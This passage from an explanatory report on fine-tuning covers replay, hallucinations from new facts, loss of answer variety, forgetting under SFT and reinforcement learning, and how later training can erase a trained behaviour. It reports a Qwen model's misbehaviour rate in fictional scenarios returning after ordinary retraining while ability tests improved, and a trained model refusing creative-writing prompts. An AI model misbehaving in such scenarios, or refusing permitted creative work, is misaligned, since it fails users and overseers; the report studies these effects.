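Replay means mixing in examples to preserve what a model could already do. De la Fuente and Conmy had the original Qwen3-32B answer 2,956 ordinary prompts unrelated to the philosophy, then added the answers to the training set, where they made up 23% of the examples. The table compares this with other recipes.

| Training | GPQA | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's philosophy answers | 48% | about 2% |
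| Philosophy answers written by Qwen itself | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's answers with replay mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers first, replay afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Replay restored the model's ability with either timing, but replay after fine-tuning also erased nearly all of the trained behaviour. The run with replay afterwards came from an earlier series of experiments, so the exact size of the difference between the two timings is uncertain.

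The likely explanation is that replay pulls the model back towards its original answers, and pulls harder the further the model has moved. At first, replay hardly changes the model, because the answers are its own. In the four-token example, "Sure" opens 70% of the model's answers and already has a probability of 0.70, so the pushes on it average out to zero. Suppose other training then lowers "Sure" to 0.39 and raises "I" to 0.50. The replayed answers still open with "Sure" 70% of the time and with "I" 20% of the time, so the average push is now +0.31 on "Sure" and −0.30 on "I".

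If replay is included from the start, the philosophy examples keep counteracting its pull toward the original model's answers. Training can then settle on changes that affect the target behaviour and leave ordinary answers mostly alone. If replay comes afterwards, no examples reinforce the philosophy any more. Because the model uses shared weights for ordinary prompts and the fictional scenarios, replay on ordinary prompts also pulls its answers to the scenarios back toward the original model's.

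This also explains why it matters which model writes the replay answers. When Claude Sonnet answered the same 2,956 prompts, the trained model scored 39% on GPQA, compared with 72% in a matching run with Qwen's answers, because Sonnet's answers don't pull Qwen towards its original behaviour.

Replay also helps when a model learns several tasks in turn. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Qwen model trained without replay dropped an average of 13.9 points on earlier tasks. Replaying the model's own answers reduced the drop to 0.65 points with a 10% replay budget and to 2.3 points with a 1% budget. Replaying low-scoring answers did worse than ordinary replay, so the quality of the answers seems to matter as well as their source.

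### New facts and false answers

A demonstration can contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how such facts affect a version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a fine-tuning set of fixed size.

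The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it adapted to the known ones. If training stopped after five to ten passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it gave more wrong answers to questions about other facts. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a straight-line formula for test accuracy in per cent:

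$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. Learning the unknown half as well lowers this to 36.4%.

A popular explanation at the time was that fine-tuning on new facts teaches a model the habit of asserting things it doesn't know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this against another explanation, that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B between a thousand and a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random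 codes.

After training on a million plausible names, the model's accuracy on facts it had known fell 39 points from its peak, compared with no more than 4 points after a million codes. A habit of guessing should have developed equally in both cases, so it would not explain the difference. With 10,000 facts, scrambling the names more and more heavily reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 7.2, then 3.8, then 2.1.

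Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each place has a vector $k$ that the network uses to look up its country. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the logit for "Greece" after a question about Milan by

$$\delta \propto k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}$$

This is a simpler form of the similarity factor in Ren and Sutherland's formula. Two city-like names have similar vectors, so a push on one also moves the other, while a random code has much less in common with Milan.

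Two remedies protected known facts well. The first penalizes the model for moving away from the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, saved after one pass through known facts. It reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. The second trains only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. With it, the model learned just 1% of the new facts. Both remedies also helped when Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 15,000 ordinary instructions.

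Interference may not be the only cause. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split real demonstrations into separate claims and checked which ones Qwen3-4B could recall before fine-tuning. They then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but different proportions of known claims in the other answers. The table shows the results of asking the trained models for 500 biographies.

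| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused | Claims that Wikipedia supported | Total supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Training on known claims made the model more accurate when it answered, but it also refused far more often and gave less correct information overall. All three training sets had the same number of refusals, so the model may have learned from the contrast between refusals and answers. The examples fitted the rule "refuse when you don't know" only when every answer stuck to known facts. In the main version of the method, the model also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing.

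*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that even a little new knowledge can greatly increase false answers if every fine-tuning example about one type of fact is new to the model. It also found more false answers on unrelated question sets.

### Less varied answers

A model that gives good answers may still give nearly the same answer every time. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion weights on the Alpaca demonstrations, then had them write several continuations of each short story in a set. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases between answers to the same prompt from 0 to 100. Lower scores mean more variety.

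| Model | Before SFT | After standard SFT | After SFT with a changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 11.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 11.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 12.7 |

Standard SFT roughly doubled the overlap in five of the models. The exception, Qwen-3-8B, had already been through post-training and kept reasoning step by step, so its answers were unusually repetitive before SFT. On a second set of prompts, its overlap also rose.

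Some of the original variety came from bad writing. A judge model rated Mistral's stories 3.9 out of 5 before fine-tuning and 4.8 after it. But fine-tuning with the changed loss restored most of the variety, and those stories were still rated 4.6, so stories can be good without being so alike.

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the loss of variety to two causes. The model learns the most common patterns in a small dataset and ignores the rare ones, and it forgets some of the range it acquired in pretraining. Their loss function addresses both. It sharpens the model's probabilities by raising each to a power and rescaling them, then calculates the push from the result. If the power is 2, a token at 0.70 in the four-token example counts as 0.91, and the push on it falls from 0.30 to 0.09. Training therefore stops raising the token's probability sooner, which leaves some probability for the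 alternatives. The loss function also gives extra weight to less likely example tokens, the opposite of the weighting that Wu and colleagues used to protect models from odd demonstrations.

In most comparisons, each half of the method increased variety by itself, which indirectly supports both causes. On a set of school mathematics problems, a Qwen model trained with both halves solved 88.0% within several attempts, up from 81.7% with standard SFT, but the share of correct attempts fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has the opposite effect, improving single attempts but reducing variety.

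### When later training erases a behaviour

The failure of replay after training suggests that ordinary data can remove a behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this on two public versions of Qwen3-32B that another team had trained on the impermanence philosophy. One version had learned only from demonstrations, while the other had first gone through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on synthetic documents about the philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions further on ordinary prompts with the original model's answers.

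GPQA scores recovered in both versions, but the misbehaviour came back. At its worst point, the version trained only on demonstrations had lost 88% of the original reduction in misbehaviour, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. If the original training had cut misbehaviour from 40% to 10%, for example, it would have risen back to about 36% and 22%. A developer who tested only the model's abilities would have seen them improve and missed the misbehaviour. Each curve comes from a single run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

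Mixing in replay while teaching the behaviour also helped it survive later training, and how much it helped depended on the replay prompts. It mattered little whether the behaviour had been taught with LoRA or by changing all the weights. During later training, updating the same LoRA weights erased more of the behaviour than adding new LoRA weights or training the whole network, at least at a low learning rate. De la Fuente and Conmy regard these comparisons as suggestive, since most also come from single runs.

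Midtraining doesn't always last, either. In OpenAI's experiments, most of its effect on realistic tasks had faded by the end of later training.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that the effects of fine-tuning are fragile because of a general property of pretrained models, which they call elasticity. They claim that pretrained models resist change, and that the more fine-tuning has changed a model, the faster it returns towards its pretrained behaviour during further training.

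Their argument treats a language model as a program that compresses all its training data. If some new data disturb the model, the change in how well it fits each earlier dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

$$|D_i| \cdot \Delta_i \approx \text{constant}$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is how much the distance between the model's probabilities and that dataset grows. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches further. If the pretraining data were 100,000 times the size of the fine-tuning set, the fit to the fine-tuning data would worsen 100,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

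The derivation's weak point is its assumption that the model learned all the datasets together, each weighted in proportion to its size. In practice, the fine-tuning data come last, and the pretraining text is no longer part of the loss. The derivation therefore can't show that a real network has such a pull, and the claim depends on experiments.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes how Ji and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of good data and then on bad data. Models trained on more good data performed better at first but deteriorated faster. Ji and colleagues also report that performance fell quickly before levelling off near the pretrained behaviour, and that the effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining.

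The return of misbehaviour in the impermanence experiment looks like elasticity too, but it is weak evidence. The later training used the original model's own answers, so its pushes already pointed back towards the original model. The midtrained version had also been trained more thoroughly and yet lost less, the reverse of what a faster return would predict. (The argument from dataset size fits better, since midtraining added data.)

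Kaplan and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a pull towards pretraining that depends on the amount of data. Fine-tuning on a million invented places badly damaged knowledge from pretraining, while fine-tuning on an equal number of coded places did almost no damage. Similarity between old and new facts predicted the damage much better than the amount of data did. Fine-tuned skills can also survive further training. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) taught a Qwen model chemistry, then software tool use, then law. With suitable settings, the model kept each skill while learning the next. Fine-tuned behaviour is often fragile, but these results suggest that its fragility depends more on the later data and the training settings than on a constant pull towards pretraining.

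### Forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning

Catastrophic forgetting is a drastic loss of old abilities during new training. In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning causes much less of it than SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average loss in performance on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement. The answers used for SFT came from a larger Llama model.

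| Trained task | Gain with SFT | Loss elsewhere | Gain with reinforcement learning | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases. A simpler kind of reinforcement learning learned less but also forgot little. The remaining explanation was the on-policy data. SFT still caused severe forgetting when it used correct answers that the model had written once, before training, but caused little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass.

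Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, suggest why this helps. Most tasks have many good solutions, and a model that learns from its own answers tends to find one close to its current behaviour. Suppose that a model must learn to refuse 90% of the time in the four-token example, where "I" and "No" both open refusals. It could open mostly with "I" (0.82, against 0.08 for "No") or mostly with "No" (0.88, against 0.02 for "I"). The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities is 1.29 in the first case and 1.99 in the second. Reinforcement learning would favour the first because the model samples "I" ten times as often as "No", whereas SFT learns whichever opening the demonstrations use.

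Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting under both SFT and reinforcement learning. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network that sorted digits into odd and even, and 71% in language models. For the digits, they also calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers mattered more than the algorithm.

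The divergence doesn't explain every case, and Chen and colleagues found that the relationship sometimes failed in their experiments. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than one trained with SFT, although its outputs had moved further from the original model's. The SFT model's internal circuits had changed more. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers an explanation based on wording, for a very simple model with one-token answers. Training on a correct demonstration also teaches the model to prefer that answer over other correct ones, which can disturb its earlier predictions. Reinforcement learning avoids this source of forgetting because it rewards all correct answers equally.

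The damage also depends on who wrote the demonstrations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on answers from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot much more, while the Qwen model did better on GPQA than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

The order of the two methods can also matter. Developers usually apply SFT before reinforcement learning, and *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that the reverse order makes models worse. In every layer, SFT changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did, so it may overwrite what the model learned through reinforcement learning.

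In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues challenged the idea that SFT has to cause forgetting. They repeated the comparison in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, but used a lower learning rate and fewer examples per step. SFT then worked better on the new task than it had with the original settings, matching reinforcement learning, and caused essentially no forgetting. In a test of tool use, similar changes lowered the score on the new task by one point but preserved nine points elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their model then did not reach the same score on the new task. Smaller batches may account for the difference, because they allow more steps in each pass through the data.

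Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with an on-policy method called self-distillation fine-tuning. In this method, the model writes its own answer while a slowly updated copy, which can see the demonstration, guides it token by token. With the best settings for each method, the two were about equally good at chemistry and tool use. On questions from the American bar exam, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while the on-policy method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The on-policy method also worked well over a wider range of learning rates. So on-policy training still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than the 2025 comparisons suggested.

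Most of the forgetting affected tasks in which the model had to write something, such as code, solutions to mathematics problems or refusals. Multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, so a developer who relied on them could miss the damage. Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign in the training loss or in the size of the weight changes. Testing old abilities is therefore still necessary, but a few tests can be enough. Three of their nine tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals of harmful prompts, led to the same choice of settings as the full set for both methods on all three new tasks.
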